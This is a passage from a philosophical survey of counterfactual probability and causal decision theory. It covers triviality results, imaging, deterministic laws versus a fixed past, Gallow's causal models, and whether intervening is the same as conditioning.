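Under the New Principle, if you learn that f is the chance function, your credence in A should equal the probability f gives to A conditional on f being the chance function. The expected-chance account likewise becomes P(B//A) = Σ P(Ch = fᵢ) × fᵢ(B/A and Ch = fᵢ). Williams's proof no longer works, because it needs the chance of A □→ B given B alone, and the New Principle gives that chance only conditional on both B and a hypothesis about the chances.

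Schwarz leaves times out of this argument, and the conflict arises only between chance functions for the same time. The chance function at one o'clock can give probability 1 to the truth about the chances both at noon and at one. But Williams's argument still fails when times are specified. When we suppose A, we use the chances just before A, and B's happening can have changed those only if B came before A. In that case, it is unsurprising that A □→ B is as likely as B. If a coin lands heads before you decide whether to bet on it, it would have landed heads whatever you decided.

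In conversation in 2014, Williams suggested to Schwarz that one could keep the Principal Principle and say that only the chances of facts that are not about chance evolve by conditionalisation. Schwarz replies that this presumably means giving up the Humean view that such facts determine the chances. He also sees no good reason for chance functions to give probability 1 to hypotheses about themselves. Finally, he argues that if Williams can make an exception for facts about chance, a defender of the Subjunctive Equation can make one for counterfactuals. This last reply seems the strongest, since the proof requires conditioning the chance of a counterfactual.

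In *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, Wu (2022) answers Williams differently, arguing that two of Williams's four premises are about different types of counterfactual.

### Briggs's argument

Briggs uses dependency hypotheses instead of chances. If you are certain of a single dependency hypothesis K, Lewis's formula for P(B//A) has only one term, P(B/A and K), which equals P(B/A). The Subjunctive Equation then becomes the indicative equation, and Lewis's proof gives P(A □→ B) = P(B). Averaging over dependency hypotheses extends this result to people who are unsure which one is true. It would follow that supposing A never changes the probability of B, at least where the dependency hypotheses don't settle whether B is true given A.

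The proof applies Lewis's formula to someone who has learned B. Schwarz objects to this step, because such a person needn't be certain that B would be the case if A were.

Replacing current credences with an ultimate prior P₀ in Lewis's formula blocks Briggs's proof, but Schwarz finds another proof. Suppose two people are both certain of K, which leaves the result of a toss to chance. One learns that A □→ B is true and the other learns that it is false. The Subjunctive Equation makes P(B//A) 1 for the first and 0 for the second, but the revised formula gives both P₀(B/A and K). Schwarz answers that the revised formula is wrong anyway, as the cat in the laboratory shows. So the Subjunctive Equation survives, but by this point Schwarz has rejected every general formula for calculating P(B//A).

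### Lewis's two results

In the 1976 paper that introduced imaging, Lewis proved that the Subjunctive Equation holds if simple imaging is correct. Simple imaging calculates P(B//A) by adding up the credences of the worlds whose closest A-world is a B-world. If A □→ B is true at exactly those worlds, the sum is P(A □→ B). Any general proof against the Subjunctive Equation must therefore assume or show that simple imaging is wrong.

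Lewis also proved a converse. Suppose the Subjunctive Equation holds for all credence functions, and you become certain that w is actual. Each counterfactual A □→ B is true or false at w, so your credence in it is 1 or 0, and so is P_w(B//A), whatever B is. All the probability must then be on a single A-world. Call that world w_A, and the result is simple imaging. (Lewis assumes that A is certain on the supposition of A, that supposing something certain changes nothing, and that supposing A and supposing B have the same effect if each makes the other certain.)

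The Subjunctive Equation therefore requires subjunctive determinacy, which Stalnaker's theory of conditionals provides. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) defines a Stalnaker conditional as one that meets the four conditions for a Lewis counterfactual and also selects a unique world.

### Facts about untossed coins

One could defend determinacy by saying there are primitive facts about what would have happened. Molinists, who follow the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina, believe that God knows such facts. On this view, it may be simply true that the coin in your pocket would have landed heads if tossed, even though no investigation could reveal it.

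A counting argument shows why the indicative equation needs extra facts of this kind. It comes from Schwarz's exchange with the linguist Stefan Kaufmann in the comments on Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Stalnaker's Thesis*. Take three equally likely worlds. A and B are both true at the first, only A at the second and only B at the third. P(B/A) is 1/2, but no proposition has probability 1/2, because every set of these worlds has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. (Kaufmann replied that conditionals don't express propositions in the usual sense.)

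In 1976, Bas van Fraassen found a way to supply the missing propositions. Schultheis's *Counterfactual Probability* explains a simple version that replaces each world with ordered lists of worlds. The first world on a list determines the ordinary facts, and the rest determine the conditional ones. "If A, B" is true at a list when the first A-world on it is a B-world. Three worlds can be ordered into six lists, and in the example the conditional is true at three of them, so its probability is 1/2.

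Schwarz accepts that there is no formal obstacle to primitive conditional facts. But these facts are supposed to be independent of other facts, while our credences in them depend on what we believe about other facts. If you know that the opaque box contains a million dollars, you must be certain that you would get a million if you took it. Why should you give no credence to worlds where the box is full but you would get nothing? And if you know that an untossed coin is fair, why must you have credence 1/2 in the separate fact that it would have landed heads? Schwarz thinks that two rational people who agree about everything non-conditional must also agree under every subjunctive supposition.

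Van Fraassen's construction derives credences in conditionals from ordinary credences, but the result is always P(B/A), the quantity evidential decision theorists use, so these questions remain open for counterfactuals. To get P(B//A) instead, we would first have to know how it depends on ordinary credences, and Schwarz says we don't.

### What "if" does after "probably"

Schwarz isn't convinced that the Subjunctive Equation is worth saving. Lewis in 1975, and later the linguist Angelika Kratzer, argued that an "if" clause often restricts another word in the sentence. In "usually, if it rains, the bus is late", the word "usually" covers only rainy days. In "probably, if Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, Marlowe would have", the "if" clause supplies the supposition for "probably". The sentence assigns a high probability to Marlowe's authorship on that supposition, rather than a probability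 to a counterfactual. If so, as Schwarz argues in *The probability that if A then B*, the evidence for the Subjunctive Equation supports only the triviality that P(B//A) = P(B//A).

The post also gives an argument based on the word "might". On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if A were the case, B might be the case" is true when "if A were the case, B would not be the case" is false. If there is always exactly one closest A-world, this makes "might" mean the same as "would". Stalnaker avoids this by reading the "might" sentence as "for all we know, B would be the case if A were". But people usually know what their own information leaves open, so on this reading their credence in a "might" counterfactual should be 1 or 0, and often it is neither. For example, if you think there is an even chance that a vase is made of steel rather than glass, you can be 50 percent confident that it might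 have broken if you had dropped it.

Santorio, in *General Triviality for Counterfactuals*, derives a related problem without using chances or dependency hypotheses. Santorio assumes the Subjunctive Equation and two links between "might" and "would":

- If you are certain that B might have happened, you should give some credence to the claim that it would have.
- If you are certain that it is false that B might not have happened, you should be certain that B would have happened.

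Suppose you give some credence to the claim that a coin might have landed heads although it would have landed tails. If you learned this, you would be certain both that it might have landed heads and that it wouldn't have, which violates the first link. So you must treat "might have landed heads" and "would have landed tails" as incompatible. Given the second link, your credences in them add up to 1. By the Subjunctive Equation, your credences in "would have landed heads" and "would have landed tails" also add up to 1. You should therefore be exactly as confident that a fair coin might have landed heads as that it would have, namely 50 percent.

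Someone who believes in primitive conditional facts can reject the first link. The link is plausible for ordinary people, but the proof applies it to someone who has learned how an untossed coin would have landed, just as Leitgeb's proof applies the expected-chance account to someone who knows everything. Anyone who rejects the link, however, must accept "it might have landed heads, but it would have landed tails", which sounds contradictory.

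The restrictor view has difficulty with conditionals that stand alone. Charlow (2015), in *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*, points out that for Kratzer "if my keys aren't in my coat, they are on the table" contains a silent "must". It therefore expresses a proposition, which ought to have a probability. Charlow argues that you should be certain of such a conditional if you learn that its consequent is true, and certain that it is false if you learn that its consequent is false. Lewis's proof then works without assuming the indicative equation. Charlow admits that the restrictor view might avoid this result if the sentence expresses different propositions relative to different information.

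Charlow's argument is about indicatives, and its premises fail for counterfactuals. If you learn that a coin didn't land heads because nobody tossed it, you shouldn't conclude that it wouldn't have landed heads if somebody had tossed it. Still, Gibbard and Harper's version of causal decision theory needs credences in counterfactuals themselves, and the restrictor view explains only what people mean by "probably, if". If Schwarz is right about that, causal decision theorists would do better to use P(B//A) directly.

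### Schultheis and Bradley

Schultheis keeps the connection between counterfactuals and chance but makes it depend on what the speaker holds fixed. Suppose you know that you didn't strike a match, and you are confident that it would have lit if you had. You can't take the chance of its lighting given a strike and all your evidence, because your evidence includes the fact that you didn't strike it. Setting aside only that fact isn't enough, since you also know that the match didn't light. Schultheis therefore uses the part of your evidence that you hold fixed when you evaluate the counterfactual. Call it E⁻, and let π be the world's initial chance function. If you know what π is, your credence in A □→ B should be

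π(B/A and E⁻).

On this view, the proposition a counterfactual expresses also depends on E⁻. This blocks Williams's argument, because although someone who held B fixed would be certain of the proposition they express by "if A were the case, B would be the case", you may express a different proposition by the same words. Santorio objects that people don't interpret counterfactuals relative to what anyone knows. Schultheis's best evidence that they do is a comparison of credences over time. Before a basketball series, you might be confident that if the Lakers beat the Clippers, they will win the championship. After the Lakers have lost, you are just as confident that they would have won the championship if they had beaten the Clippers. Schultheis explains this by saying that both sentences express the same proposition, because the information you hold fixed afterwards is the information you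 had before.

Schultheis derives the principle by considering your credences just before you decide not to buy a lottery ticket. At that point, your credence in winning given that you buy one should match the chance. This conditional credence should also equal your credence in "if I buy a ticket, I will win", which expresses the same proposition as your later counterfactual. Anything you have learned since then but don't hold fixed shouldn't change your credence in that proposition.

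Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, replaces chance with the credences of an imaginary Expert. The Expert reasons perfectly and knows everything that it is physically possible to know at the time, which includes most facts about the past but not the results of future chance events or which counterfactuals are true. Your credence in a counterfactual should be your expectation of the Expert's credence in B given A:

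P(A □→ B) = Σ P(Ex = π) × π(B/A),

where Ex stands for the Expert's credence function and π here ranges over what it might be. Before the toss of Morgenbesser's coin, the Expert gives a bet on heads a probability of 1/2 of winning. Afterwards the Expert knows that the coin landed heads, so you should be certain that you would have won.

Bradley also uses an example from Dorothy Edgington to show the problem with relying on earlier chances. The winner of a lottery with 10,000 tickets says, "I am glad I rubbed my rabbit's foot, because otherwise I would have lost." On the unrestricted expected-chance account, the winner is very probably right, since any ticket had only a tiny chance of winning. But the Expert knows which ticket won and that rubbing the foot made no difference.

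When A is false, the Expert knows that it is false, so the ratio formula doesn't define the Expert's credence in B given A. Bradley therefore uses a theory in which conditional probabilities are basic. But suppose an investor made a fortune from housing and could have invested in ostrich farming instead, which did badly. The Expert knows about the fortune but should ignore it when judging whether the investor would have made one from ostriches. The Expert should still take into account how badly ostrich farming did. Schultheis also suggests an existing rule for what people hold fixed, rather than offering a new theory. This is Edgington's rule, which holds fixed everything that happened before the time of A, and later events that don't depend causally on A.

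## What stays fixed when an act is supposed

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and any earlier state of the world together entail everything people do. A world where you act differently must then have either different laws or a different past, so holding the past fixed, as Edgington's rule does, requires different laws. An imaging function moves probability to such worlds, so it has to determine whether the laws or the past differ, and what you would be thinking if you made a choice you had every reason not to make.

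### The laws or the past

Lewis held in 1979 that the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small miracle, meaning an exception to the actual laws, would have occurred, probably inside the agent's head. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, lets the past vary instead, and argues that the variation can be tiny. In the deterministic theories that physicists take seriously, a small enough change to the initial state keeps a world as similar to ours as one likes, for as long as one likes.

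Either answer can lead causal decision theory astray. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2023), adapts two examples from Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take a. But let q be your credence that you will take it. On Lewis's account, if you take a you get $10, but b would have required a miracle and paid $11. If you take b you get $1, but a would have required a miracle and paid nothing. So

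U(a) = 10q and U(b) = 11q + (1 − q) = 10q + 1,

and b is worth $1 more whatever you expect to do. Dorr's account avoids this result but gives the same bad advice when the bets are about the initial conditions of the universe, which you also know.

Dorr would still rather hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Suppose Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a true deterministic law L. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Frank could also answer any regret about a foolish act by pointing out that L would have been false if he hadn't done it.

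Dorr's account has a similar consequence for Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the early state of the universe, together with L, entails that there is no glass on her lectern. If someone had put one there, she would have been wrong. Dorr finds this much easier to accept because of the kind of claim Lavinia chose. Deterministic laws may well be simple enough for people to believe and care about, but a description of the early universe that settled where the water glasses are would need far too many decimal places for that.

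Schwarz isn't satisfied with this. His post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* discusses a case of Ahmed's in which you enjoy raising your hand but strongly want the world to have been in a state 10,000 years ago that, given the laws, entails that you lower it. On Dorr's account you should lower your hand, since the past would then have been as you want it. To Schwarz this looks like one-boxing, because the ancient state is in effect a prediction that you can't do anything about now.

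An earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism*, describes a case that is also a problem for evidential decision theory. You have strong evidence for both L and a hypothesis P about the early universe, which together entail that you will lower your arm. Lowering it signals that you accept both, while raising it signals that you reject their conjunction. You want to signal the truth, so you should lower it. But in every possible world where you raise your arm, L or P is false, so your signal is true. If you lower it, there is a small chance that your signal is false. Raising your arm is therefore the better option under any kind of supposition limited to possible worlds.

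Schwarz has suggested allowing impossible worlds, a proposal that Williamson and Sandgren develop in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). More recently he has leaned towards saying that subjunctive supposition is undefined in these cases, so that there is no fact about what you should do. That is a serious drawback when you are deciding whether to affirm a law you have strong evidence for, because Schwarz himself thinks you clearly should.

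### Counting only what an act would cause

Perhaps the theory should ignore anything that the act wouldn't cause. If Frank donated $1,000 to charity, then on Lewis's account his career would have been a mistake, but the donation wouldn't have made it one. Howard Sobel's decision theory, which Schwarz examines in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, uses a conditional with this restriction. This conditional, written A ⇒ B, is true if B is the case and would still be the case if A were, or if B isn't the case but would be as a causal consequence of A.

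If we put this conditional into Gibbard and Harper's formula, Frank can donate the money. But suppose someone asks Frank to affirm or deny L. Tim will believe whatever Frank says, and Frank wants Tim to believe the truth. Frank is about to affirm L. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied L, it would be false and Tim would correctly believe that it was false. Frank's words would have caused that belief, so the restriction doesn't exclude it. The two answers are equally good if L is true, and denial is better if Frank has any doubt about L. If Frank simply cares about speaking the truth, the restricted formula gives his desire no weight, because the truth of what he says is not an effect of his saying it.

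Sobel's own formula sums over whole worlds:

U(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ w) V(w).

A whole world includes everything that happened before the act, so it seems wrong to call it a causal consequence of the act. If a world is never a causal consequence of an act, A ⇒ w is true only if w is actual and the agent does A there. The formula then adds up P(w) × V(w) over the worlds where the agent does A. Suppose you can take $0.50 or $1, and your credence that you will take the dollar is 0.1. Taking the dollar is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and taking the fifty cents is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 (the post has 0.4), so by this formula you should take the fifty cents.

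Sobel can't have intended this, but Schwarz shows that the restriction distorts utilities whenever it makes any difference. Suppose that at some worlds the ordinary counterfactual A □→ w is true and A ⇒ w is false. The formula leaves out the probability of those worlds, so its weights sum to less than 1 and pull the utility of A towards 0. If you care only about doing A, and every world where you do it has value 1, then A should have a utility of 1, but weights that sum to 0.7 give it a utility of 0.7. Likewise, an act certain to cost you $100 is evaluated as if it cost $70. If there are no such worlds, the restriction does nothing, and Sobel's theory is the same as Gibbard and Harper's.

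### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow wants to say both that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same if you had chosen differently. Gallow's account uses causal models, which consist of variables and equations that show how some variables depend on others. For a bet on a coin, let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W be your winnings in dollars. The equation is

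W := B × H,

where the sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. Suppose you didn't bet and the coin landed heads. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, change B to 1, leave H alone and recalculate W, which is now 1. (If B had an equation of its own, we would delete it first.) A counterfactual is true if some correct model gives this result.

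A model with one equation is correct if it meets three conditions:

- The variables don't overlap, which requires every combination of their values to be possible.
- The equation still holds in all worlds not too different from ours in which the right-hand variables take any of their values.
- The right-hand variables don't influence each other.

One model has a variable for your bet and another for whether there is a miracle. On Lewis's view, the nearest worlds where you bet differently contain a miracle, so your choice may seem to influence whether there is one. Gallow replies that some nearby worlds where you make the *same* choice in a slightly different way also contain one. Your choice therefore doesn't determine whether there is a miracle, the model is correct, and there would have been no miracle if you had chosen differently. A second model gives the same result for the initial conditions,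 so you should take bet a in both of Gallow's examples.

But no possible world combines a different choice with the same deterministic laws and the same initial conditions. Gallow therefore rejects the principle that if two things would each have been the case, whatever they jointly entail would also have been the case. No correct model contains variables for the choice, the laws and the initial conditions together, because one combination of their values is impossible. As a result, the theory does not cover a bet on the laws and the initial conditions together.

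Schwarz raised eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, and Gallow answered them in the comments in January 2023. One concerns a variant of Morgenbesser's coin. Someone flips the coin gently with the left hand if you bet, and vigorously with the right if you don't. You don't bet, and the coin lands heads. Gallow's model implies that you would have won if you had bet, but Schwarz doubts this because it would have been a different flip. Gallow answers that the model is incorrect because your bet influences the flip, although a full treatment would need equations that allow for chance. Schwarz then asks about a case in which both hands have the same probability of producing any given speed and spin. The bet then makes no difference to the chances, but it still seems wrong to say that you would have won.

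Another objection uses laws that contain a parameter, which could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. Given the actual initial conditions, the value 1 leads to a history in which a famous event happens and you decline to bet that it didn't. The value 0 leads to a history in which the event never happens and you do bet. Suppose one variable represents only whether the laws have this general form, whatever the parameter's value. All combinations of the variables' values are then possible, and Gallow's conditions imply that if you had bet that the event never happened, you would have won. Gallow at first denied this, but agreed the next day that the published conditions have this result. A stricter requirement from a 2016 paper fixes this by applying the conditions at the relevant counterfactual worlds too. Schwarz finds this odd, since a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure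 from ours.

The most damaging objection seems to arise when two bets are offered as a package. On Gallow's theory, you should accept a bet that wins $1 if there is no miracle and loses $1 if there is one, and you should accept the same bet on the initial conditions. Gallow responds that good bets on two propositions needn't add up to a good bet on their conjunction. If you bet by flipping a coin, it can be reasonable to bet that it won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will do neither.

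That is true, but a package that pays the sum of two bets isn't a bet on a conjunction. (The payoffs in Schwarz's post don't quite match the sum of the two bets, but that doesn't affect the objection.) Suppose you will actually refuse the package. In every world where you accept it, either the laws or the initial conditions are different, so at least one bet loses and you get $0 at best. Yet on Gallow's theory, each bet is worth $1.

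### Acting against your own reasons

Schwarz's 2019 post *Why would you do that?* describes a problem that arises even without determinism. Suppose you choose B because you have every reason to. If you had chosen A, would you have had different beliefs and desires, or would you have acted against your actual ones?

Suppose first that your beliefs and desires would have been different if you had chosen differently. You are afraid of heights and sensibly stay away from a cliff edge. If you had gone there, you wouldn't have been afraid, and you may well prefer being at the edge without fear to being away from it and afraid. The theory would then imply that you should go. The same problem arises for Professor Procrastinate, who declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If he had accepted, he would presumably have believed that he would finish, perhaps because he had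 a stronger sense of duty, so the theory implies that he should accept. It would also follow that you would maximise expected utility whatever you chose, but surely people can choose badly.

If your beliefs and desires stay the same, you walk towards the cliff because of some glitch in your brain. You would then presumably turn round at once, puzzled and alarmed, and look for a doctor. People don't have this scenario in mind when they consider how good it would be to go to the edge. But Gallow's Causal Independence appears to require it, because your choice doesn't influence the desires you had beforehand. Schwarz adds that giving some probability to each kind of world only combines the two problems.

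A commenter called Dmitri, presumably Gallow, proposed a solution based on an example from Ned Hall. "If I had worn a pink shirt today, Bob wouldn't have noticed" can be true, even though Bob would notice a shirt that suddenly turned pink. To evaluate the sentence, we take for granted that shirts don't change colour, so we imagine that the speaker put on a pink one this morning. When we suppose an act in a decision problem, we could likewise take for granted that choosing doesn't change your desires, and that you choose for reasons that continue to move you until you have finished. You would then go to the edge, frightened, without turning round. We could also take for granted that Procrastinate can't stick to his plans.

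Schwarz doubted that this was enough. If you had no reason to go to the edge and someone asked you on the way why you were going, either you would notice that you were making a bizarre mistake, which ought to trouble you, or you would have lost the ability to reflect on your choices. He also pointed out that the pink shirt requires a change in the past, which decision theory usually has to rule out. The proposal gives sensible advice about the cliff and the review, but only because someone has picked the assumptions that produce it. Dmitri accepted that decision theory would need its own account of which assumptions to make.

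### Interventions and imaging

An intervention changes a variable in a causal model and deletes its equation. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that interventions explain the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Both theories could use ordinary conditional probabilities, but causal theorists would condition on an intervention that brings about the act, written do(A), instead of on the act itself. For example, people who take a food supplement may be healthier only because they also exercise more. In a controlled trial, the researchers decide who takes it, and the correlation between the supplement and health disappears.

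In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz objects that there may be no intervention to condition on. A robot still has decisions to make even if its program fully determines what it does. In other cases the only intervention might be a random electrical fluctuation in the agent's muscles, which the agent can't control.

A further objection, which Schwarz develops from Reuben Stern's work, shows that conditioning on an intervention is not subjunctive supposition. Let I be an intervention and O an outcome it has no influence on. You are unsure about the chances. According to H₁, I and O each have a chance of 0.9, and according to H₂, each has a chance of 0.1. Both hypotheses make I and O independent, and you give each hypothesis credence 0.5. Then

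P(O) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

and P(I) is 0.5 for the same reason. But I is evidence for H₁:

P(H₁/I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.

Conditioning on I therefore gives

P(O/I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Your credence in O rises from 0.5 to 0.82, although you are certain that I does nothing to bring O about. On Meek and Glymour's proposal, you should act on this correlation if O is desirable. But the expected chance of O on the subjunctive supposition of I is still 0.5.

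Stern solves this by conditioning within each causal model separately and averaging the results, weighted by your current credences in the models. This is Lewis's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Schwarz at first went further and suggested dropping interventions altogether. In Newcomb's problem, one model could make it certain that the box is full and another that it is empty. Conditioning on the ordinary act within each model then favours two-boxing.

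Schwarz retreated in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. Causal modellers usually require that a model have no unnecessary arrows, meaning arrows one could remove and still have a graph that fits the probabilities. If the box is certain to be full whatever the forecast was, the arrow from the forecast to the box is unnecessary, even though the forecast caused the box to be full. An orthodox treatment therefore seems to require a single model that leaves the contents uncertain. Averaging over models then makes no difference, and the theory has to rely on interventions again. But an agent who expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever they decide can hardly regard the decision as an independent intervention. Schwarz concluded that even Stern's theory seems to recommend acting on merely evidential correlations in such cases.

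In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber proves a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. He considers acyclic causal models, in which no variable influences itself through a chain of others. A context is a full list of values for the variables that have no equation. Each context determines exactly one world that obeys all the equations and, after an intervention, exactly one world that obeys the remaining equations. The intervention therefore moves all of each context's probability from the first world to the second. This is Lewis's simple imaging, and the resulting probabilities are also the probabilities of the model's counterfactuals.

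For the Newcomb agent from the first table, the context can consist of the agent's disposition and whether the predictor makes a mistake. The four contexts have the same probabilities as the four worlds in the table (0.18, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.72). An intervention that makes the agent one-box cuts the link between disposition and choice but doesn't change the forecast. The box is full with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, as it was under imaging, so a single causal model can recommend two-boxing after all. Schwarz's problem arises when the intervention has to be an event that the agent can condition on. Huber's intervention is a change to the model, and nothing in the agent's world has to correspond to it.

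So the two results rest on different assumptions and don't conflict. In an earlier version of the paper, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber notes that once the model is given, all uncertainty is about the context. An intervention doesn't change the probabilities of the contexts. In Schwarz's example, though, the intervention is evidence about the chances, so conditioning on it changes the probability of O.

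Huber also claims that intervening is a kind of conditioning, and that one version of causal decision theory is therefore a form of evidential decision theory. The formula is

Σ P(u) × P(B/A and u),

with a sum over contexts u. This is Lewis's formula again, with contexts as the dependency hypotheses. It is "conditioning" only in the sense that one conditions within each context, and the weights P(u) stay as they were before the supposition.

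Huber suggests that the formula also works for someone who doesn't know which causal model is true. That seems wrong if P is the person's credence averaged over models. Suppose U is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one model, A and B both happen exactly when U is 1, and in the other, exactly when U is 0. The models are equally likely whatever the value of U, and A doesn't influence B in either. Intervening on A in either model leaves the probability of B at 0.5. But given A and the value of U, you can work out which model is true and be certain of B. Huber's formula therefore gives B a probability of 1. This is the same mistake as in Schwarz's example, and Stern's averaging over models avoids it.

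Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, also rewrite interventions as imaging. In their example, Alice thinks a fire in her office building has a probability of 0.5 percent. The alarm goes off in 98 percent of fires and 15 percent of the time when there is no fire. If she supposes indicatively that the alarm goes off, the probability of fire rises to about 3.2 percent. If she supposes it subjunctively, the probability of fire stays at 0.5 percent, because they delete the arrow from fire to alarm. The probability that everyone leaves the building is 98 percent either way.

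Gebharter and colleagues then choose an imaging function that yields these figures. It divides each world's probability among the alarm worlds in proportion to their probabilities after the intervention. The totals are right, but the individual transfers are strange. A world with a fire transfers 99.5 percent of its probability to worlds without one, as if the fire would probably not have happened had the alarm gone off. Even alarm worlds lose some of their probability to other worlds, which violates Schwarz's condition. Huber's transfers avoid the first problem because they keep each context fixed. Gebharter and colleagues say they aren't trying to capture similarity between worlds, and that other imaging functions might work too. They also warn that, without causal constraints, generalised imaging can turn any probability distribution into any other. Their function satisfies those constraints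 because Alice already has a causal model of the alarm.
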